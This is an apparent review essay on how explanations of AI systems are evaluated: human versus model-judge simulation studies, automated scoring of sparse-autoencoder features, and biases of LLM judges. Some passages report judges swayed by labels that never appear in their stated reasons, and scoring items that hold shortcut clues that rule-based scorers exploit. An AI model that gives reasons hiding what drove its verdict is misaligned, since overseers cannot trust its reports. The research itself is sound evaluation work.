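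The follow-up also compares methods on a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described its dentist concept with words about scholarship and professors, and another with words about dentistry and teeth. The readers, small models that answered without reasoning first, scored 71.2% on average with either method, which would probably surprise a human reader. Stronger models might make more use of the difference between the descriptions.

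### The same test for people and models

In a January 2026 study, Hong and Roth gave people and language models nearly the same prediction task, with and without explanations. In the human part, 28 students saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Most of the students used language models often but knew little about research on explanations.

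Each of the 50 starting questions had seven kinds of follow-up. Language models wrote three of these kinds, and the other four came from controlled edits, such as adding context, replacing a term, changing "all" to "some", or altering an assumption. In one case, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace bowling pins, and the follow-up question was whether they could if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight.

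With the explanations, people's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points (from 61.4% to 63.4%), though their confidence rose much more. Across all the explained models, the stronger model judge (GPT-4.1) gained about 15 percentage points of accuracy and the weaker one (GPT-3.5 Turbo) about 30. At face value, the explanations helped the model judges about seven to fifteen times as much as they helped people.

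But people had to choose yes or no even if they had no idea, while the judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. This is how the weaker judge could be right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of yes/no question, which is worse than chance.

The appendix makes a closer comparison possible. The judges' rows below are averages of the published results for GPT-4's explanations only, so the explained model is the same for everyone:

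| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, no explanation | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Weaker judge, with explanation | 74 | 10 | 16 |
| Stronger judge, no explanation | 55 | 10 | 35 |
| Stronger judge, with explanation | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| People, no explanation | 61 | 39 | – |
| People, with explanation | 63 | 37 | – |

Some of the published figures are inconsistent (in one row the stronger judge guesses on only 52.8% of questions but is right on 56.1%), so the averages are approximate. The judges' figures also cover many more questions than the 50 that people saw.

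Most of the judges' gain comes from declining less often. When the stronger judge did guess, it was right 84% of the time without explanations and 87% with them. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have been right on 72.5 questions without explanations (55 + 17.5) and 81 with them (72 + 9), so its gain would have fallen from 17 points to 8.5. The weaker judge's gain would have fallen from 30 points to 14.5.

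Forced guesses would probably beat a coin toss, which would shrink the gain further. If the stronger judge were right on a share a of the questions it declined, its gain would be

17 × (1 − a) points.

That is about 7 points if its forced guesses were as good as people's predictions without explanations (61%), and about 3 points if they were as good as its own voluntary guesses (84%).

Follow-ups that add context to the question provide a check on this reasoning. The stronger judge guessed on about 96% of them even without an explanation, so it had little to gain from declining less often. With an explanation, its accuracy rose by only about 1 point, while people's rose by 6 points, their largest improvement.

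The human gain is uncertain too. With 100 questions of each kind, or 700 in each phase, a 2-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +7 points if the predictions are treated as independent. Explanations may therefore not help people at all, or may help them about as much as they helped a stronger judge that had to guess. The data don't support the conclusion that explanations help models many times more than they help people.

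The accuracy figures may hide a similarity between the judges and people. With explanations, people became much more confident but hardly more accurate, while the stronger judge became much more willing to guess but its guesses became only slightly more accurate. Guessing more often raised the judge's accuracy score, whereas people's confidence was recorded separately from their accuracy. The similarity is incomplete because the judge's extra guesses were mostly right.

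### Did the judges predict what people predicted?

The usually quoted agreement figure of about 60% comes from the weaker judge, which matched people on 60.1% of questions without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger judge's agreement with people averaged about 57% both with and without explanations. In these comparisons, people and judges answered the same questions.

Agreement of 57% is very low when there are only two possible answers. People were right 61.4% of the time and the stronger judge 72.5% (counting declined questions as coin tosses), so they would agree 55% of the time by chance, given only their accuracies. With explanations, the agreement expected by chance is 58%. The stronger judge therefore predicted people's answers about as well as an unrelated reader of the same accuracy would have.

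Agreement also depended on the kind of question. With explanations, the weaker judge matched people on 82% of questions with added context but on only 30% of those with an altered assumption. Hong and Roth don't report how often two people agreed, so it isn't clear how much higher a good stand-in could have scored. They also don't explain how they handled questions the judges declined to answer.

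The participants' written reasons help show how people use explanations. Participants predicted well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up question, but struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing but irrelevant detail. If a language model judge gives only yes/no answers, we can't tell whether it makes mistakes for the same reasons.

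### What a model brings to the reading

A language model reading an explanation often knows the same things as the model it is trying to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points to an example in the 2023 study. A model explains that a bee hummingbird can't balance a pea on a scale because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up asks whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what the explained model believes a dollar bill weighs. Another language model, trained on much the same text, may well believe the same. A person who doesn't know what a dollar bill weighs can understand the explanation and still be unable to predict the answer.

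Model readers can share the explained system's mistakes as well. In their 2026 tests, Poché and colleagues used equal numbers of texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and incorrectly. A reader that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, readers that saw only the task description and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time. Even if they matched every one of its correct outputs, they must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors:

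0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

They did this without seeing an explanation or any examples of the classifier's behaviour. Some of these "errors" may be texts with doubtful labels, where people would also agree with the classifier's answer. Others may be mistakes that language models tend to make and people don't, which would give a model reader an initial advantage over human readers.

Explanations can also improve predictions by revealing facts about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict three models' answers to questions about short passages. When GPT-5 mini saw Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning, its predictions exactly matched Llama 3's later answers 24.0 percentage points more often. They also matched the other two models' answers 18.2 points more often on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage,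 and only the remaining 5.8 points seem to be specific to Llama 3.

Human volunteers also have limited patience. The average prompt in the ConSim experiments was about 2,000 tokens long. A model can process every line of a list of concepts and examples thousands of times over, but a volunteer is likely to skim it, forget the beginning or settle on a shortcut. None of these experiments measured how much of the difference between people and models comes from limited patience, but it should matter more as explanations get longer.

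These advantages differ from one model reader to another, so the choice of reader can determine the result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five readers ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8 got no benefit from two models' ordinary explanations. After training, the same two models wrote explanations that helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate. The new explanations contained confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the model's answer. To predict how people would react, a researcher would first have to know whether people read more like the weak models or the strong ones, which the experiment can't show.

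### Information in the text and information a person can use

Mayne and colleagues give the best recent evidence that explanations contain information about the models that write them. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five other models predicted the answers, and the study measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

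normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%). A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so the benefit didn't come only from general knowledge about the task.

By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's first study scored (0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 5%. The questions were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A high score for model readers would show that an explanation contains information some reader can extract, but people could still score low if they used little of that information.

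Chen, Zhong and colleagues give a printout of a network's weights as the extreme case of an explanation that is perfectly faithful but unusable by people. Anyone who could run the calculation from it would predict every output, but no human reader could do so. The SimEvals study found a milder gap between trained agents and people, in which the agents learned to use LIME explanations much better than people did.

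The gap also matters for misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations led all five model readers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. A person would probably have been fooled too, because the stated principle clearly implies that it would not swerve. It is harder to guess how people would respond to an explanation that misleads only some of the models, or to one with a misleading detail that a model would ignore.

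A study that uses a language model as the reader can also miss a benefit that people would get. Imagine a system that advises against taking a medicine with grapefruit juice and explains that grapefruit slows the breakdown of some drugs. A language model has already learned this from its training data, so the explanation may not change its predictions about other drugs. A patient who has never heard of the effect may need the explanation to predict the system's next warning correctly. Researchers who used the model to choose which explanations to test on people would discard this one.

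## Automated scoring of descriptions of a network's features

Researchers test explanations of single features inside a network, as well as explanations of a system's answers. They describe a feature in words, then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. A large network can have millions of features, too many for people to work through, so language models usually write and score the descriptions.

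### Features and sparse autoencoders

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to re-express this list in terms of many more features, only a few of which are active at once. If x is the original list, h the list of feature activations and x̂ the list rebuilt from h, the basic version minimises

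‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|hᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, the second penalises activity in the features, and λ sets the balance between them. Training produces the features but no labels for them. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, gives the example of a feature that is active on words such as "round" and "circular". To label this feature, a person or a model has to identify what those words have in common.

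### From description to score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that several later studies use. It works as follows:

1. The network processes a large body of text (10 million tokens), and the pipeline records where each feature is active.
2. A language model sees 40 short snippets in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description.
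3. A scorer, which is also a language model, gets the description and new snippets and predicts where the feature is active.
4. The pipeline compares the predictions with the recorded activity.

The scorer therefore acts as a simulator. In the example from Jin and colleagues, the description mentions words for round or circular shapes, and the 15 test snippets include a watch with a circular bezel and a crater with a circular structure. Another snippet is about the eleventh round of a racing series. A scorer that applies the description literally will answer no to that snippet, which is wrong if the feature responds to the word "round" in any sense.

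The oldest of the three common scores is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer predicts how strongly the neuron or feature is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler yes/no tasks. In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

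Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "round" only when the word describes a shape, but its description is just "the word 'round'". The description will do well on fuzzing, where the marks in the active snippets fall on that word. It will do worse on detection if the test includes a snippet about the eleventh round of a race, which fits the description but doesn't activate the feature.

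Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 snippets. The last column compares the average rating of each description with its automated score:

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Cost per 100,000 features (Llama 70B) | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strength of activity on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
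| Detection | Whether the feature is active in the snippet | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marks are in the right places | $676 | 0.69 |

The scores that need less compute track human ratings about as well as simulation does. With 81 descriptions, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so it isn't clear that fuzzing is the best of the three. The human raters also judged how well a description fitted a text, which is easier than predicting where a feature will be active.

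### A worked item set

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used set of eight tests for SAEs, one of which is a version of detection. For each feature, this test gives GPT-4o mini a description and 14 shuffled snippets. Ten are random, two are the snippets where the feature is most active, and two more come from a draw that favours stronger activity. The score is the share of the 14 that the model gets right.

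Any one feature is rarely active, so suppose all ten random snippets are inactive. A scorer that always answers no is then right on 10 of 14, or 71.4%, without using the description at all. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving the two kinds of snippet equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active snippets answered yes + share of inactive snippets answered no).

| Scorer's answers | Right out of 14 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
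|---|---|---|---|
| No to everything | 10 | 71.4% | 50% |
| Yes to the two strongest snippets only | 12 | 85.7% | 75% |
| Yes to all four active snippets and two random ones | 12 | 85.7% | 90% |
| Yes to the four active snippets only | 14 | 100% | 100% |

A description that is too narrow might produce the second row, and one that is too broad might produce the third. Plain accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. It also makes ordinary results look impressive, since 92% on this item set is only about 72% of the way from the score for always answering no to a perfect score.

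Other measures have the opposite weakness. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use the F1 score, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of active snippets that the scorer finds. If a share p of the snippets are active, always answering yes gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Labelling every snippet active gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the snippets are active and 0.26 when 15% are. Lasy and colleagues use 15% and report an average of 0.49 for one model, while an earlier team that used an even split reported more than 0.8 for most of the components it described. The two figures can't be compared because of the different mix of snippets alone.

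Random snippets also make the test easy, because a sentence about a cancelled transaction is hard to confuse with one about round shapes. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes near misses, which are texts close in meaning to the description but just outside it. If a description mentions only flat circles and the feature is also active on spheres, a near miss about a ball will show that the description is too narrow, while ten random snippets probably won't.

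Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, have a model write five sentences that should activate a feature and five that should not, then run them through the network. People could write these sentences instead. The result would then show whether the feature's description gives people a correct idea of the feature beyond the snippets that happened to be in the test.

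### How closely people and scorers agree

Several teams have compared their model judges with people, but the people did different jobs:

| Study | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 3 annotators, 30 features, 450 predictions each | Describe a feature, then predict where it is active | 97.3% agreement with the model; correlation of feature scores 0.74 |
| Lasy and colleagues | 2 raters per item, 150 items | Decide whether marked tokens fit a description | Agreement 85.7% with the model, 80.7% between people |
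| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 3 graduate students, 100 features | Match a description to text written while the feature is amplified | The model passed a test for replacing annotators |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 researchers, 40 features | Rate an account of how a feature links inputs to outputs | Rank correlations with the model of 0.81 and 0.78 |

The 97.3% agreement between people and the model (GPT-5 mini) is not just due to most answers being no. Five of the 15 snippets in the published example mention something round. If people and the model each said yes to a third of all snippets, they would agree on 56% by chance, and 97.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.94.

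However, the annotators wrote their own descriptions before making their predictions, so the study compares a person doing both tasks with models doing both. The comparison is good evidence that the models find the same patterns in the snippets as people do, but it doesn't test whether people can use the descriptions that models write.

The correlation of 0.74 is lower because it compares scores for whole features, and with 15 snippets per feature, one different answer can move a feature's score by 6.7 percentage points. The correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators. Jin and colleagues use the scores to compare five ways of training SAEs, and four of the averages lie between 0.912 and 0.924. A check on 30 features can't show that people would see any difference between those four.

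*RouterInterp* describes experts, which are blocks of a network that process only the tokens sent to them, but the scoring works in much the same way. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between people and the model and 0.49 between two people. These kappas are much lower than the percentages of agreement because the raters gave one of the two answers about three times as often as the other. Each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the safest reading is that the model agreed with a person about as well as another person did. The comparison doesn't show how often the people were right about what the expert would do.

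Students in the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues read a description of a feature and three sets of text, and had to pick the set the network had written while the researchers artificially amplified that feature. They were not asked to predict the feature's activity. GPT-4o mini picked the right set more often than the students and passed the alternative annotator test, which measures whether a model can replace an annotator. This supports using the model for that task. It is weaker evidence of what human readers learn from a description, since the model may notice a faint pattern across a dozen short texts that people miss.

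In a second check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features directly. Their ratings mostly agreed with the automated results about which methods were better. The exception was a method that describes a feature by the words it promotes, which people rated slightly lower than expected from the automated test of outputs.

### When the test itself is faulty

If people and a model judge the same items and disagree, the model may be at fault, for example because it reads descriptions too literally. The test can also be faulty if its items give away the answer. People may then agree with the model almost perfectly, and nobody will notice the problem.

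Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such clues in fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their descriptions. The main sample was 1,001 runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 active snippets and 5 inactive ones, and two things set them apart:

- **Cropping.** The active snippets are 17 tokens long and centred on the point of strongest activity. In 91.3% of them, the strongest token is exactly the ninth. The marks go on the strongly active tokens, so the ninth token nearly always has one.
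- **Marking.** In the inactive snippets, a random-number generator chooses which tokens to mark, but it restarts from the same seed every time. The marks therefore fall in the same places, which almost never include the ninth token. There are also more of them, 3.6 per snippet on average compared with 1.9 in the active snippets.

A rule that outputs "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, ignoring both the description and the text, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. A rule that only counts the marks reaches 0.969. The language models that had the description reached 0.838.

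The first figure is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code, and so which seed, produced the stored runs. If the marks in the inactive snippets were instead placed at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880. That is roughly the expected score, since 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would land on the ninth about 21% of the time. The rule would then beat the models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not clearly better than chance. The counting rule would still score 0.969 because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

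None of this shows that the models used the clues. Chen looked at the items on which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three models. Eleven were active snippets with no mark on the ninth token, and the models correctly said yes to 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive snippets with a mark there, and all three models rejected all five. Sixteen items is a small sample, but the answers show no sign that the models followed the position of the marks.

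It is less clear whether the models were counting the marks. They did somewhat better on features where counting works well (a rank correlation of about 0.3), but those features may just be easier.

The clues still change what a score means. A balanced accuracy of 0.838 isn't evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description can do better. The snippets themselves also contain information about a feature's activity. When Chen trained a small scorer on them to simulate activity, it scored 0.526 on new features with descriptions and 0.438 without descriptions.

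It is less clear that the clues lead researchers to rank features wrongly. The main test used Jev, a commercial scorer whose maker has not disclosed its training data. The paper declares no affiliation with the company and no funding from it. Jev's average simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets to 0.331 on ordinary text cut at random points, but it ranked the 49 features in a similar order both times, with a correlation of 0.73. On the ordinary text, its score fell to 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features, so it was clearly using them. Jev did well, but these results cover only one product and one SAE. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters also scored much lower with shuffled descriptions (0.019) than with the right ones (0.194).

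Other pipelines have different clues or none. The current version of the code from Paulo and colleagues marks the same position in every inactive snippet, and a rule based on that position reaches 0.978. The describing model has also already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. SAEBench's snippets have no marks to exploit. *RouterInterp* puts a similar number of marks in its inactive and active snippets, which should remove the clue from counting marks.

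A human study can reveal clues like these if some of the participants don't get the right description. In this invented example, three groups see the same snippets, and the numbers are balanced accuracy:

| Test items | Right description | Another feature's description | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clues | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Clues that people notice | 85% | 70% | 70% |

A study with only the first group would give the same result for both sets of items. The other groups show that in the second set, people can score well above chance without knowing anything about the feature. But people may never notice that the ninth token matters, especially if nobody tells them which answers were right. A result of 50% without a description therefore doesn't prove that the items are sound, and researchers should also test whether simple rules can answer them.

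Removing the clues would be better. Chen proves that if the marks in active and inactive snippets come from the same distribution, every rule that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%. Nobody has yet tested items built this way, at least for Neuronpedia's features.

### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

An accurate score can also mislead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others were the models before any training. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE.

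The random and trained networks had similar fuzzing scores in many settings, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control that replaced each token with new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the scorer wasn't just marking everything as correct.

The likely explanation is that a random network still responds to the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on, say, the word "however", and a description that says so will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

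H = −Σ pₜ × log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activity. H is 0 if the feature is active on one token only, and 3 if its activity is spread equally over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random ones it tended to stay low.

People would probably give the random networks high scores too, because "active on the word 'however'" is an easy description to apply. Adding more raters or removing clues from the snippets wouldn't change that. A good prediction of where a feature is active isn't evidence that the network has learned something interesting.

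To expose this mistake, a human study would have to ask for a different prediction, such as the trained network's outputs on new texts. Participants would get descriptions of the features active in each text. Half of them would get descriptions from the trained network and half from its random copy, without knowing which. If both sets of descriptions helped equally, the benefit couldn't come from anything the network had learned.

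Low scores can also mislead. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. People asked to predict where the feature is active would probably struggle too, but they might easily recognise its effect in what the model writes.

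## Biases of model judges that rate explanations

Researchers can check a prediction about a feature against the feature's recorded activity. They usually have no comparable way to check a rating of an explanation's quality, so a model judge's biases can affect the results uncorrected.

### How researchers prompt a model judge

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used a typical prompt for comparing two answers. The prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator and tells it to decide which of two responses to a question is better overall, considering correctness and clarity. The model returns the number of the better response and a brief reason.

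In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 14 models rate explanations of film recommendations on six qualities, such as transparency and persuasiveness, and compared the results with ratings from 216 people. The models' rankings of the explanations agreed moderately with people's, but their ratings agreed poorly.

Some disagreement can come from the instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) examines how researchers use SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The human annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5, but later studies had model judges score one summary at a time or compare two, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

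### Bias and random error

Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish two kinds of measurement error. Random error makes a judge's ratings vary when it rates the same thing again. Systematic error, or bias, pushes the ratings in the same direction every time. Averaging over more ratings removes only random error.

Suppose people would rate explanation A 3.6 out of 5 on average and explanation B 3.4. A judge's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge also adds 0.5 points to B because B is longer. Its averages therefore approach 3.6 for A and 3.9 for B. The table gives the chance that the judge correctly puts A ahead:

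| Ratings per explanation | Without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 25 | 76% | 14% |
| 100 | 92% | 2% |
| 400 | 99.8% | under 0.01% |

If a model judge is biased, collecting more ratings only increases confidence in the wrong answer. As with calibration errors, a bias distorts the comparison between explanations only if it affects them differently. For example, a preference for length distorts the comparison when one method writes longer explanations.

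Consistent ratings are therefore weak evidence that a judge is right. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), model judges and 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The judges almost always agreed with each other on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but they matched people's labels 74% to 88% of the time on those criteria. They matched only about 58% of the time on brevity, the criterion on which people disagreed most.

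### Position and length

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge with no position bias picks the first response half the time. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the deviation from half ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the most capable models generally had less bias, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both exceeded the 5-point limit the paper had predicted for them. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no position bias in reasoning models, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, not on judging.

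Some small models still have a very strong position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was reversed. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in only one.

The direction of position bias can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in the same test, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A correction estimated on one task may therefore make the bias worse on another.

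*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models for length bias by asking them to compare two summaries, one of which had been padded with redundant text. With an ordinary prompt, the padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone, without changing its facts, had an effect of the same size.

### A judge's own output

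A judge may give its own explanations higher scores because they are better, not because it is biased. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own texts 0.86 points higher than those of other models, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences between the texts. But telling a judge that a text was its own or another model's biased the scores.

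*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares how a judge treats its own poor answers with how it treats equally poor answers from another model. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and prefers another model's wrong answer 35% of the time on the same questions. Only 5 of those 40 points would be self-preference, and the rest would come from the judge's difficulty with the questions.

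Some judges seem to favour related models. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated each system's quality together with the judge's biases and still found that GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider.

The best direct comparison between a model judge and people on explanations found no sign that the judge favored its own. In *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models explained where an AI agent had gone wrong on its way to a false answer. GPT-5 and three people then rated 100 of these explanations, written by five models. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's, compared with 0.44 for a standard measure of word overlap. On GPT-5's own explanations, its average rating differed from the human average by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the gaps for other models were similar.

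Liu and colleagues gave the judge unusually good help, including a scoring guide and a human-written explanation of each error. The explanations it rated also varied a lot in quality, so much of the ranking was easy. Across the whole benchmark, the five models' average scores ranged from 0.4 for Llama 3.3 70B to 2.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study could also have missed a small preference for GPT-5, because its 100 explanations were divided among five models.

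### Labels of source and date

The two cue experiments tested whether judges react to information that isn't part of the answer. Marioriyad and colleagues took 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to lay people's questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added invented labels, such as a sentence attributing the first response to a human expert, then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

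When the first of two explanations was labelled as dating from 2025 and the second from 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the dates swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. The same swap shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices by 16 points. Labelling one explanation as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. The labels never appeared in either judge's reasons.

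Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. These are the shifts on the stories, in percentage points, towards the story labelled as new, human-written or by an educated author:

| Judge | New or old | Human or AI | Educated or uneducated | Reasons mentioning the label |
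|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0% to 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 0% to 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 0% to 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 0% to 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 0% to 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 0% to 5.5% |

Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects with no consistent direction. These judges are all old models now, and labels may affect newer ones less.

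Averaged over all judges and labels, judges mentioned the label in 10% of their reasons when judging explanations and 2% when judging stories. But when judging explanations, Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma in 58%. A mention doesn't show that the label affected the choice, so a judge's reasons are a poor way to find out what did. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between explanations, although swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

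Some shifts in rating are reasonable, since a careful reader might also distrust a scientific explanation from 1950. That defence is weaker for a short story, and it doesn't explain why the judge's output so rarely mentions the date when the date affected its rating.

### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also bias a judge through its content. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. For each item, the researchers changed only the explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini had written to support the answer.

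| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberately persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques did. The judges also accepted more correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

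To find out whether the judges had become more lenient or less able to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

discriminability = z(W) − z(R),

criterion = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Higher discriminability means that the judge is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower criterion means that it is more lenient. Applied to the averages in the table, a plain explanation lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84, while discriminability goes from 0.54 to 0.61.

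The researchers calculated both values for each judge and got nearly the same result. The criterion fell by an average of 0.39 with plain explanations, and 12 of the 14 judges became more lenient. The average change in discriminability was small and not clearly different from zero.

Two control conditions suggest that the judges were responding to support for the specific answer. Vague text that only sounded like an explanation made them slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from another question made all 14 judges much stricter. When given a plausible explanation, judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

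Better judges are harder to mislead. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves 93.2% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected only from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers in the main set when they saw explanations, though Luna became more lenient on a second dataset. The researchers ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may overstate the problem for judges that reason longer.

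### Which biases people share

A comparison with human ratings can reveal a bias only if people don't have it too. Several of these biases have no comparable human measurement, so the placements below are partly provisional:

| Bias | Model judges | People | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking down hedged wording | Yes | No | Models only |
| Marking down reasonable inferences | Yes | No | Models only |
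| Preferring one's own output | Mixed evidence | Raters didn't write the texts | Models only, where it exists |
| Gender and ethnicity labels | Little or none | No comparable measurement | Possibly people only |
| Position | Yes, especially in small models | No comparable measurement | Unknown |
| Date, education and age labels | Yes | No comparable measurement | Unknown |
| "Human" or "AI" label | Yes | Yes | Both |
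| Missing false statements | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Length | Yes | Correlation only | Probably both |
| Leniency towards plausible text | Yes | Indirect evidence | Probably both |

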